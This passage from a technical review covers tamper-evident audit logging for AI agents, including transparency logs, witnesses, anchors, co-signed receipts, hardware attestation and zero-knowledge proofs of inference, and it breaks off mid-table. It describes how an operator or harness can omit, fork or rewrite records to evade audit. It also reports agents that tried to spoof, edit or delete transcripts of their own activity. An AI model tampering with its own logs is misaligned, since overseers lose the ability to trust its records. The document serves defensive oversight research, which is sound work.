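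Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, not that its contents are accurate. They also note that an issuer may register some statements and withhold others. They advise relying parties to reject any statement that lacks a log receipt from a service they trust. This gives the insurer a reason to register refusal letters, which customers will see, but not internal notes that it never expects to show anyone.

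### Profiles for AI agents

Several Internet-Drafts adapt SCITT to agents by adding rules about what a statement must contain and what the service must check. Toraman's draft registers action receipts. Each receipt is signed, then placed in an envelope that is also signed, possibly by a different signer. The service must check both signatures and refuse the statement if it can't obtain the inner signer's key. Otherwise a trusted company could wrap a forged action receipt in a valid envelope and get a genuine log receipt for it. The subject on the envelope must also match the name of the chain inside, so nobody can file one agent's actions under another's name. Toraman says no one has yet published a reproducible demonstration of registering such an action receipt with an outside service.

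*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) assigns the transparency service to an "evidence custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent. The operator must produce exactly one record for every material action. Material actions include payments, contracts and decisions affecting a person's rights. The custodian rejects a record if its sequence number leaves a gap or if the operator captured it more than 300 seconds before submitting it. These rules would catch an insurer that deleted record 57 before submitting record 58, but not one that left out an action and numbered the rest consecutively. The draft expired on 15 October 2026.

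Emirdag uses a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree and claims that a record's chain digest gives the same guarantee as an inclusion proof. The digest does fix the record's place in the chain, but to connect that record to a digest published a year later, an observer needs data from every record in between, and must rely on the custodian's signature until she obtains it. A Merkle proof for one record in a tree of a million takes 640 bytes.

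*Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), also an individual draft, registers the permit for an action before the agent acts. The Internet-Draft on Agent Action Capsules, which Rampalli's proposal extends, includes actions that a control stopped.

### Two histories from one log

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees. In the example, record 5 is the supervisor's note that the refusal was wrong, with digest 66. The operator shows the regulator the tree with root 84. In the customer's version, it replaces the note with a harmless entry whose digest is 20:

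```
20 × 7 + 31 = 171  →  71
71 × 7 + 77 = 574  →  74
08 × 7 + 74 = 130  →  30
```

The customer's log receipt for her refusal contains the digests 24, 29 and 74, and it verifies against the signed root 30. The regulator's log receipt also verifies, but against a different root, 84. Showing different histories to different observers is called a split view, or equivocation.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can fork, showing different users conflicting versions of its history, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Birkholz and colleagues require that logs not fork, but let each service decide how to prevent it.

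A consistency check gives the customer some protection. Next month, she can ask for a proof that the current tree extends the one with root 30. The operator can supply that proof only by extending the false tree, which it has to maintain for as long as she keeps checking. She will catch the operator if it switches her to the regulator's tree, but not if it keeps showing her the false one.

If the customer and the regulator compare what they hold, they will find different roots for a log of eight records. To prove misconduct to a third person, however, they need the operator's signature on the number of records as well as on the root. In the format that Steele and colleagues define, the signature on an inclusion proof covers the root but not the tree size. The customer's three digests would pass the same check if the log receipt gave the size as five, six or seven, so the operator could claim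 that root 30 belonged to a smaller tree. It could not produce a consistency proof to support this claim, but failing to produce one is weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures. Many logs close this gap by signing a checkpoint that contains the log's name, size and root.

Most customers will never compare checkpoints with a regulator, but witnesses can do it for them. A witness is an independent party that checks and signs a log's current root. In the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof that starts from the last checkpoint the witness signed. The witness checks the proof and, if it is valid, signs the new checkpoint. A witness that has already signed root 84 will not sign root 30, because no valid proof connects them. Sigsum, a logging project, builds this exchange into its logs so that users don't have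 to organise comparisons themselves.

A witness's signature means only that the witness has not seen a conflicting tree. The first time it signs, it has no earlier tree to compare. If the customer and the regulator rely on different witnesses, the operator can show each group of witnesses a different tree. They should choose witnesses from the same list and require signatures from a large enough share of it, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends. If both accept signatures from any three of the same five witnesses, their sets must share at least one witness, and if that witness is honest, it cannot have signed both trees. If they require four of the five, their sets share at least three, and the operator would have to corrupt all three, but no checkpoint is acceptable when two witnesses are offline.

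Witnesses do not read the entries, so somebody else, perhaps a regulator or a consumer group, has to look through the insurer's statements for false or suspicious ones. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues also lets a service whose signing key has leaked roll its log back to a point before the leak and issue new log receipts. A witness would refuse to sign the shortened log, because no consistency proof can connect the old tree to the new one. The service's operator would have to explain the rollback to its witnesses and start afresh with them.

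Witness networks are still young. The transparency.dev article counts 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines that custodians run in various places, and says that one team, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network. Because the devices all run that team's software, they are less independent than 15 separate organisations would be. On transparency.dev, TrustFabric describes its production witness as still in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists witnesses for testing and staging, and a production one under construction.

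#### What a log receipt is worth offline

Specifications for agents differ on how much registration achieves. According to Emirdag, SCITT guarantees that two relying parties cannot see different versions of the same chain. Toraman made a similar claim in the June 2026 version of a draft, but withdrew it in the August version and warned that registration alone does not protect an offline holder from a split view. An inclusion proof shows that a statement is in the tree that the log presented, and a person who never contacts the log cannot discover whether others were shown a different tree. If the insurer gives her the log receipt, that receipt is evidence supplied by the party under examination.

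Toraman's later position is correct, as the roots 84 and 30 show. The customer would be better protected if the insurer also sent her a checkpoint signed by enough witnesses on a list she trusts. She could check those signatures offline too. Toraman's profile does not require this, and Toraman tells relying parties to get such protection from the log's surroundings.

### Choosing an anchor

An anchor is a digest lodged with a system that the insurer does not control, as evidence that the data existed by a certain time. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a service that would date documents without reading them. A client sends in a digest, and the service returns a signed certificate with the time and a link to the previous client's certificate. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert its certificate between certificates that other people already hold. Today's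 timestamping authorities mostly follow a simpler standard, RFC 3161, in which the authority signs the digest and the time, so users have to trust its clock and its key.

According to Brömme's *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), even an honest insurer might want anchors to protect its records from its own software. Investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents found that agents had tried to spoof, edit or delete transcripts of their own activity.

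According to Brömme, an anchor dated 11 March proves only that the record existed by then. The insurer may have written it earlier, and it may be false. When several agents send digests to a blockchain at the same time, fees and network delays can change their order of arrival, so the records need sequence numbers to establish the order of events. A record that includes something nobody could have known before a certain time, such as the latest anchor, can be no older than that time. If the insurer anchors an approval and then copies that anchor into the refusal, an observer knows that the approval record existed before the refusal.

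An anchor also does not prove that only one version exists. The insurer could get timestamps for two conflicting refusals on 10 March and later show whichever suits it. The main kinds of anchor differ in how easily an observer could find the other version.

| Anchor | What the observer relies on | Could she find a second version? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's signed digest, sent to others | The insurer's key, and recipients who keep their copies | Only if recipients compare |
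| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and key | Not usually, since it need not publish what it signs |
| Transparency log | The log operator, with witnesses and people who read the log | Yes, if both are in the log under the insurer's name |
| Public blockchain | The blockchain remaining available and unaltered | Yes, if the insurer used the same account for both |

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a public blockchain. At the end of each epoch, the recorder hashes the epoch's Merkle root together with the previous epoch's hash and publishes the new hash there as an anchor, so the next anchor reveals a missing epoch. If the same account publishes two anchors for one epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

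Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for blockchains when companies share no trusted intermediary. Suppose an agent at the insurer delegates a task to an agent at a foreign repair company, something goes wrong, and each company blames the other. Neither will accept the other's log, and they never agreed on a timestamping authority. A public blockchain gives them a record that neither controls, and the anchor remains there if one of them goes bankrupt. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the companies need no prior agreement about where to lodge commitments, but each must still know which account and blockchain program belong to the other. The blockchain holds only digests, so they also need the underlying records, which either company can refuse to hand over. Many of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum rely on a single operator to order transactions, which can delay an anchor.

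Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, they accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They project that blockchain anchoring would cost between about $0.23 and $68,850 per 100,000 events, depending on the network and epoch size. The household insurer is in the easier position, because its regulator could name an acceptable log for the whole industry. A blockchain would add little for the customer, who would still need the regulator or a court to get the file.

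The insurer can rewrite any record it has not yet anchored, whichever anchor it uses. If it anchors once a day, it has up to a day to alter a record. It could also postpone an anchor when it wants more time to make changes, and nobody will notice unless someone outside the company expects anchors on a schedule.

### Renewing old evidence

A signed timestamp is reliable only while its signature algorithm is secure. Once someone can forge signatures under an algorithm used in 2026, they can put a 2026 timestamp on a record they wrote in 2040. The IETF's Evidence Record Syntax (RFC 4998, published in 2007) deals with this by renewing evidence before the algorithm fails.

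If the signature algorithm is weakening, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp for that digest under a stronger algorithm. Suppose the insurer's archive does this in 2033 and the old algorithm fails in 2036. In 2040 a forger could imitate the 2026 timestamp but not the 2033 one, so a court can see that the 2026 timestamp already existed before anyone could have forged it. If the archive waits until 2037, renewal doesn't help, because the old timestamps might already be forgeries. The archive can renew many old timestamps at once by putting them into one Merkle tree and getting a single new timestamp on the root.

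A weakening hash function requires more work, since someone might find a different record with the same old digest. The archive has to hash the original records and all the earlier evidence with a stronger function, then get a timestamp for the result. An insurer that has erased a claims file and kept only its digest can't renew the link between them, so if a copy of the file turned up later, the match would still depend on the old function. A customer who kept her own copy could have the link renewed without the insurer's help.

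Signatures will probably need replacing before hash functions do. A large quantum computer could break the signature schemes in common use today, while known quantum attacks on SHA-256 are far less effective. A root that many observers saved would therefore still be useful after its signature became easy to forge. Emirdag names ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, as a candidate for a future version of the profile. The draft already lets an operator register a change of key or algorithm as an entry in the chain, and requires the custodian to keep the old public keys. Later entries then protect the contents of earlier ones. But the chain's digests do not cover the old signatures, so evidence of who signed a record must be renewed separately.

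IPng already publishes both an ML-DSA key and a conventional Ed25519 key for its test witnesses. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so signatures from five witnesses would grow from 320 bytes to 12,100. The inclusion proof for a million records would stay at 640 bytes because it contains only digests.

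## What signed records cannot show, and what can be added

Suppose the insurer's log for March holds 57 refusals. Every signature is valid, the hash chain is unbroken, witnesses have signed the latest checkpoint, and each refusal followed the slow-leak rule. The insurer tells its regulator that the agent followed the rule throughout March. The log has integrity, because nobody has changed its entries. But the insurer's statement also depends on completeness, meaning that the log contains every refusal the agent made, and nothing in the log can establish that.

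### Why clean entries cannot prove compliance

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent refused 57 claims and followed the rule each time. In the other, it also refused a 58th claim in breach of the rule, and the insurer never recorded it. The signed entries, the chain and the checkpoint are the same in both histories, because they cover only the 57 refusals that the insurer recorded. An auditor who sees nothing else must therefore give the same answer in both cases. Since the agent complied in only one of them, the auditor can only answer that these records do not settle the question.

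A longer log would not help, because a refusal could be missing from a log of a million valid entries as easily as from one of 57. The auditor needs a record that the insurer does not write and that would differ if the agent had refused a 58th claim. For example, if an outside company prints and posts every refusal letter, its job list would include the 58th letter.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy:

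- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one authenticated action covered by the claim violated the policy.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions complied.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

A single violation refutes a statement about every action. If the insurer states that its agent refused no claim above £5,000 on its own in February, one signed record of the agent refusing an £8,000 claim on its own that month disproves the statement, whatever else the log contains or omits. Supporting the statement is harder, because the auditor has to rule out every unrecorded exception.

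Refutation is harder when the violation is an omission. If the policy requires an approval for each refusal and the auditor finds none, the auditor must also know that the register of approvals is complete. Otherwise, somebody may have given the approval and the insurer lost the record.

The verdicts apply only to precise claims. Before anyone reads a record, Zhao wants agreement on the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The approach comes from financial auditing, where auditors test separately whether the recorded transactions took place and whether the books contain every transaction.

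Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent record-keepers are always accurate. The impossibility result holds without these assumptions, since an auditor could then decide even less, but the result that one violation is enough depends on them. For example, a thief with the insurer's key could fabricate a refusal that broke the rules, so a careful auditor would also look for the customer's letter.

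Kamimura makes a stronger claim for cryptography, writing that auditors can prove they have received all records by combining Merkle proofs with sequence numbers. Those methods can reveal that a record was removed, but not that an action occurred which nobody logged or numbered, so what Kamimura calls completeness is not enough to support the insurer's statement.

### One claim about emails, with five sets of evidence

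Zhao tries out the verdicts on an invented firm, using records written for teaching; no agent was run. The firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to a claim that an auditor can check: every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, before the email goes out, a person must approve a grant (a formal permission) that names the recipient and the attachment's digest.

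Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own. An authorization server logs grants, and the firm's identity team supplies that log to the auditor. Every external email has to pass through a mail gateway, which logs each delivery and computes the attachment's digest itself. The IT department supplies the gateway's log.

| State | Evidence, and who wrote it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
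| A | The firm's configuration lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | For email tx-19, the logs of the agent, the server and the gateway agree on recipient and attachment, and the server logged a person's approval | This email complied |
| C | For email tx-23, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | March claim contradicted |
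| D | For email tx-31, the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, while the gateway's log lists four | Fourth email undecidable |

State A cannot show what the agent did in March because a configuration only records what the agent could do. In state B, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. These entries confirm the claim for one email, but the claim covers all the emails.

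State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. The agent's software recorded that a user had confirmed the email, but it could have recorded the same thing if nobody had clicked. *AI Identity Management System*, a draft by an IETF working group that Zhao cites, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The server's log, which the agent cannot write to, has no matching grant, so the email broke P-7. The verdict does not establish whether the user meant to send the email or who is legally responsible for it.

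The same draft sets minimum fields for audit records. These include the action requested but not its details, so a record with only those fields could show that sending an email was approved, but not which recipient was approved.

In state D, the firm lost the server's log while moving data to new storage. Zhao argues that the auditor should not report a violation, because the grant may have existed, but should report the lost log as a separate fault. This gives the firm an incentive to lose logs, since a lost log can never contradict its claim. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court may assume the worst about missing contents, which would remove much of the incentive.

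The agent may have sent the fourth email in state E by a route that its software does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The gateway could resolve such cases in future by recording which program sent each email.

The gateway and the authorization server are independent of the team that runs the agent, so their records may satisfy an internal auditor. But they belong to the same firm as that team, so a customer in a dispute with the firm would do better with an outside email provider's log or the message in the recipient's mailbox.

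### What an action receipt leaves open

Even when the log does contain the action, its record supports fewer conclusions than a reader might expect. Toraman lists what an action receipt under the draft does not establish:

- that the agent's decision was correct, safe or wise
- that the recorded inputs were true or complete
- that the person named as approver authorised this exact action before it ran
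- that the system receiving the request carried it out
- that any physical effect followed

The insurer's software issues the action receipt at the gate that lets an action through, so the receipt does not cover what happens afterwards. For a £3,200 payout, the verdict "EXECUTED" means the gate sent the payment or tried to, and the bank may still have rejected it. If the agent hires a contractor to dry a floor, the contractor's system may report the job as complete while the floor is still wet.

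Toraman would cover these later stages with separate signed documents, one from the system that reports the outcome and another from a witness who observed the effect. The witness would judge the effect against a criterion the parties set before the action. The draft does not define the format of either document. A companion draft covers payments that leave a trace on a public ledger, where an observer can check them without relying on the payer.

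A record that names an approver does not prove that this person approved the action. Even if the approver signs the specific action, as Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend, an observer can confirm only that the approver's key signed a decision about it. The observer cannot tell whether the approver was holding the device or read what was on the screen.

Toraman also warns against counting keys as separate witnesses, because one organisation can hold many keys. Checking software should label two signers independent only if it can establish that they belong to different organisations. None of the implementations Toraman reports on can do this.

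When an approval is missing, the insurer may have made no claim about approval, or it may have made one without giving the observer acceptable evidence. The question may also not apply to that kind of action, or the evidence may be inconclusive. Toraman requires checking software to distinguish these four results, because none of them shows that nobody approved the action.

### A recorder outside the agent's software

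Agent logs usually come from the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. If the model outputs "pay", the harness can discard that output, query the model again, and get "refuse". It can then log and sign only the second output, and the signature will be valid.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a recorder that the harness does not control. It sits at the two places where a harness has to interact with the outside world, logging every request and reply on the model side, and every program that starts and every file that changes on the other. The recorder links its entries in a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest entry.

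An auditor then compares the two accounts. The harness left out any entry that appears only in the recorder's account, such as the answer "pay", and invented or rewrote any entry that appears only in its own. In a test where the harness's own hash chain still verified, this comparison caught all 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications.

Both recording points are necessary because a harness can give the model the same false information that it writes in its log. If the harness tells the model that a failed check passed, the recorded model traffic also contains the false result. The log of programs may still show the failure, because a program ends with an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

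The recorder has only the exit code of the last tool in a run, not the text of its output, because that output never goes back to the model. The recorder also cannot confirm the prompts that the harness itself writes, because no other party witnesses them.

Dai and colleagues assume that the harness cannot write to the recorder's files or reach the model by another route, and that the operator is honest. The recorder therefore protects the insurer from its own faulty or compromised software. It protects the customer less, because an insurer that runs both the harness and the recorder can rewrite both sets of records.

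An auditor who gets copies of the model calls directly from the company that hosts the model does not have to trust the insurer for them. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies for a set of their runs and found that they matched the recorder's byte for byte. But such copies cover only the model traffic, so they would include any false information that the harness sent to the model. If the insurer ran its own model, there would be no outside copy.

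### Signatures from the other party

When an agent calls an outside service, the service also knows what the agent asked for. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service should sign the action receipt, so that neither the agent nor the company running it has to be trusted to report the call. Suppose the claims agent buys rainfall data from a weather company. Under Figuera's protocol, called Sello, the exchange goes as follows:

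1. The agent presents a signed access token that contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The weather company checks the token and supplies the data. It writes an action receipt with the type of call, digests of the request and the answer, the result and the time.
3. The company encrypts the action receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
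4. The owner hashes the token, looks up everything in the log under that hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent does not hold the weather company's signing key, so it cannot forge or alter these receipts. Figuera also limits the damage if someone steals that key. Once the company revokes the key, the owner rejects every receipt added to the log from then on, whatever date the signer wrote in the receipt. A thief can still forge receipts between the theft and the revocation.

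An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, and its owner cannot tell whether it was idle or acted elsewhere. A service can collude with the operator or sign a receipt for a call that never happened. The log could return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and all ten would pass every check. As remedies, Figuera suggests that logs sign a statement that their search results are complete, that owners download the whole log, or that services register each receipt in several logs.

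The main practical obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

In this example the insurer owns the agent, so the customer could not read the receipts. The receipts would help an insurer that suspects its hosting company of altering records. A regulator that obtained the token could count the receipts in the log and then require the insurer to decrypt them. The decrypted receipts would show what data the agent received, but not why it refused the claim. The refusal is a change in the insurer's own database, and no outside service witnesses it.

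If only the weather company signs, the insurer can say that the company invented the call. If both sign, neither can later disown the record or alter it alone. Figuera describes one such system, Signet, for tools that use MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools). The tool server has its own key and co-signs the record of its response. Signet does not connect to a public log, and its list of trusted keys is a manually edited file. The two signers can also agree to sign a false record or to keep no record.

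A "co-signed" receipt may lack the service's signature. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), an Internet-Draft now in version 02, uses signatures from the agent that made the call and the party that delegated the task to it. The service signs nothing, so the format works with services that were not built to support it. But if the insurer's intake agent delegates a claim to its claims agent, both signatures come from the insurer.

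xkumakichi acknowledges that two signatures do not amount to two observers when one operator controls both keys. The delegating party's signature means only that it accepts the record as an account of what it delegated. It may never have seen the result. An observer who receives a co-signed record should therefore find out who the signers are and who controls their keys.

### Attesting which software a machine loaded

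Hardware attestation is a signed report from a machine about the software it has loaded. The hardware hashes the software as it loads. An observer sends a random number, and the machine signs the hash and the number with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. The number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one. The observer then compares the hash with that of the approved software. In the IETF's architecture for attestation, which Kamimura adopts, a separate verifier can assess the report, so the customer would not need the expertise to do it herself.

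Attestation can make omissions harder. Suppose only one program can refuse a claim, and it must send a record to an outside log first. If attestation shows that the insurer's server loaded that program, the insurer cannot skip the record without changing the program or finding a way around it. Someone must have read the program to know that it works this way. Attestation also would not show that a clerk can refuse claims from another screen, or that the plumber's report is forged.

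Companies are also developing attestation to protect secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for processing encrypted data that only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read. An insurer could use similar servers to hide medical details from the company that hosts its agent.

With attestation, the observer has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the operator. That means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things such as timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Attestation also ties the insurer to particular chips.

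The weakest point for the customer is physical access, because the insurer or its hosting company controls the building where the machine is kept. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on noze's company blog, attestation on Nvidia's H100 chip is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could recover the keys that some processors use to sign their attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid report about software that never ran.

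The H100's protection also excludes denial of service, so it doesn't stop someone from cutting a machine off. An insurer could disconnect the server after an action but before the program reports the result.

### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without requiring trust in the chip. The insurer commits to the model in advance, as in the sealed envelopes of Kroll and colleagues. It can then prove that this model answered "refuse" without disclosing the model or the neighbour's statement that the model read.

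Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the computation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that

```
[1 2]   [2 0]   [4  4]
[3 4] × [1 2] = [10 9]
```

The checker picks random numbers, say 1 and 5, and multiplies both sides by them. On the left, the second matrix turns (1, 5) into (2, 11), and the first turns that into (24, 50). On the right, the claimed answer gives (24, 55). The results differ, so the claim is false. The 9 should be an 8. For matrices with n rows and n columns, ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps and this check takes about n². Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, which also cover the rest of the computation and don't require the verifier to handle the matrices at all.

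Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains why language models are difficult to fit into such a system. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and their results can change slightly with the number of requests a server handles together. One changed word then changes all the words after it. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always gives the same answer to the same input.

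The proof system works with remainders after division by a large prime, which a cheat could exploit. If the prime were 7, a cheat could claim that 3 × 4 = 5, because 12 and 5 both leave a remainder of 5. Solberg's prime is about 2 billion, and a model's internal sums can come close to that. The system must therefore also prove that the numbers stay small enough to rule out false matches.

Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The newer systems in the table date from November 2026. Their hardware and tasks differ, so the times are not directly comparable.

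| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s for a sample of the computation | 8 MiB | Intended, but part of the proof is still open |

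Anthropic's FlashProve handles the largest model, though that model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token (a word or part of a word). Solberg notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per graphics processor at 71 to 93 times the time a server with eight graphics processors needs to read the same text.

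Proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is affordable for a £3,200 claim. Proofs would cost more for an agent that calls its model dozens of times per claim, but there are bigger difficulties than cost.

- The insurer has to use the whole-number version of the model. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5, this version's preferred next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.
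- Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights (the numbers that make up the model). They therefore suit models whose weights are already public.
- If the insurer rents a model from another company, only that company can produce the proof.

Song objects to whole-number versions because companies don't run them. FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the ordinary computation and allows for rounding, which gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times the resources. *Towards Verifiable AI* goes further and checks only the values along paths through the model. Committing to a run takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof grows to about 3.4 MB.

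It also matters exactly what statement is proved. If the agent wrote "Refuse the cost of the floor, but pay for the pipe" and somebody cut the sentence off at the comma, FlashProve would accept the shorter text as a valid answer, according to Solberg. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have, and that any random choices came from a starting number fixed in the statement.

None of these systems establishes that the input was true. If the insurer feeds the model a forged plumber's report, the proof is still valid. Song adds that such a proof shows only that the company has a computation matching the answer. An insurer could decide to refuse a claim and then find a computation to justify the refusal.

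The insurer could also omit runs. It could submit the claim to the model ten times in slightly different words, get "pay" nine times and "deny" the tenth, and prove only the tenth run. To discover this, the customer would need a record of all ten runs from someone other than the insurer.

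## Laboratory tests of cost, tampering and omission

Hashing and linking a record takes far less time than proving what a model computed. Sable takes a minute and a half to prove 4,096 tokens, while prototype loggers from 2026 typically write a tamper-evident record in under 50 microseconds (millionths of a second). Tests of tamper detection are less informative than their perfect scores suggest. There is much less evidence on how often an agent's log leaves something out.

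### What recording costs

Kao timed a prototype on a 16-core server with up to a million synthetic events containing random data. One thread took 28.4 microseconds to produce each signed record, or about 35,000 records a second. All 16 cores produced 280,000 a second. That is an eightfold gain from sixteen times as many cores, although Kao calls the scaling near-linear. The average latency given for the 16-core run, 5.7 microseconds, is also inconsistent with this throughput, which works out to one finished record every 3.6 microseconds across the server, or one about every 57 microseconds per core.

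The storage estimate is also hard to reconcile with the format. Kao puts a million records, with signatures and "minimal metadata", at a few gigabytes, but twelve digests and a signature per record come to only 448 megabytes. Without metadata, reaching even two gigabytes would take about 60 fields per record. The metadata may account for the difference, but Kao neither lists it nor reports a measured file size.

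An insurer that decides a few thousand claims a day could ignore both discrepancies. A more serious limitation is that Kao timed no other kind of log, so the benchmark cannot show how much time the fixed-size format adds compared with an ordinary signed record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues did include a baseline. They ran the Flight Recorder in five configurations on one Apple computer, adding a layer each time. A program generated sequences of up to 10,000 tool calls, and they repeated each test 30 times with different random seeds. For 10,000 calls, the results were:

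| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Eight-field record in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With signed anchors | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system adds 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with the plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the full system's totals.

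The median also doesn't reflect the slowest step. Every hundredth event closes an epoch, and the recorder then builds a Merkle tree and signs a blockchain transaction, which takes about 30 milliseconds. Averaged over the epoch, this adds 300 microseconds per event, six times the median. A deployed recorder could do this work in the background, but even if it didn't, the delay would be small compared with a language model call, which usually takes seconds.

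Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real traces from SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds. But the five traces contained only 38 events in total, too few to fill one epoch of 100, and none was an approval or a delegation. The traces are reasonable evidence about short coding tasks but weak evidence about a claims agent that refers cases to supervisors.

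Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured a similar time for another Python prototype, at 22.42 microseconds per event for a hash-chained log, against 0.24 for adding an entry to a list in memory. The increase is 93-fold because the baseline does almost nothing. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani describes the recording time per event as effectively constant, although it rose from about 27 microseconds in a log of 10,000 events to 39 in a log of 100,000.

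The three designs cannot be ranked by these times. Kao's design signs every record, the Flight Recorder signs once per epoch, and Nakrani's prototype signs nothing. The tests also used different machines and programming languages.

#### The price of an anchor

The Flight Recorder's most quoted cost, $2.30 to anchor 100,000 events, is partly a measurement and partly a projection. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to Base Sepolia, a test network, and recorded the gas each one used. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum and similar blockchains meter work. The average was 91,800. They then assumed a gas price of 0.01 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) and an ether price of $2,500. With 100 events per epoch, 100,000 events need 1,000 anchors:

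`1,000 × 91,800 gas × 0.01 gwei × $2,500 per ether = $2.30`

The same anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at an assumed gas price of 30 gwei. The gas figure should be the same for anyone who runs the same program, but the dollar figures change with the market. The calculation leaves out the separate fee that networks such as Base charge for posting data to Ethereum.

Smaller epochs cost more and leave the insurer less time to rewrite records before an anchor fixes them. If the agent produces one event a second, epochs of 100 events leave a window of 100 seconds. Epochs of ten events reduce it to ten seconds and raise the projected cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test signed digests or a timestamping authority, so their figures show that blockchain anchoring can be cheap, but not that it is better value than these alternatives.

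### Why every edit came to light

Nakrani built 2,000 logs and damaged each one by editing an event, swapping two, deleting one or inserting a forgery. The checking software reported a fault every time. Nakrani acknowledges that this result follows from how the logs are constructed. An edited event escapes notice only if its new digest equals the old one, which has a probability of about 1 in 2^256. The mathematics gives far stronger assurance than the experiment, since 2,000 trials without a miss would on their own establish only that the miss rate is probably below 0.15%.

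Such a test can still find bugs, though only those the tester thinks to provoke. If the programmer had forgotten to include the timestamp in the hash, for example, an edited timestamp would pass verification, and a test that edited every field would expose the mistake.

Nakrani's perfect score for detecting deletions also needs an explanation, because a chain that loses its last event still verifies. Either no trial removed the last event, or the software stored the expected length or final digest elsewhere. The trials did not include an attacker who changes the chain and then recomputes it. Nakrani excludes that attack from the guarantee and leaves outside anchoring to future work.

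Bindschaedler and colleagues did test the end of the log. They tried each attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last two, in a single run. The table shows how many attacks the checking software reported.

| Attack | No hash chain | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
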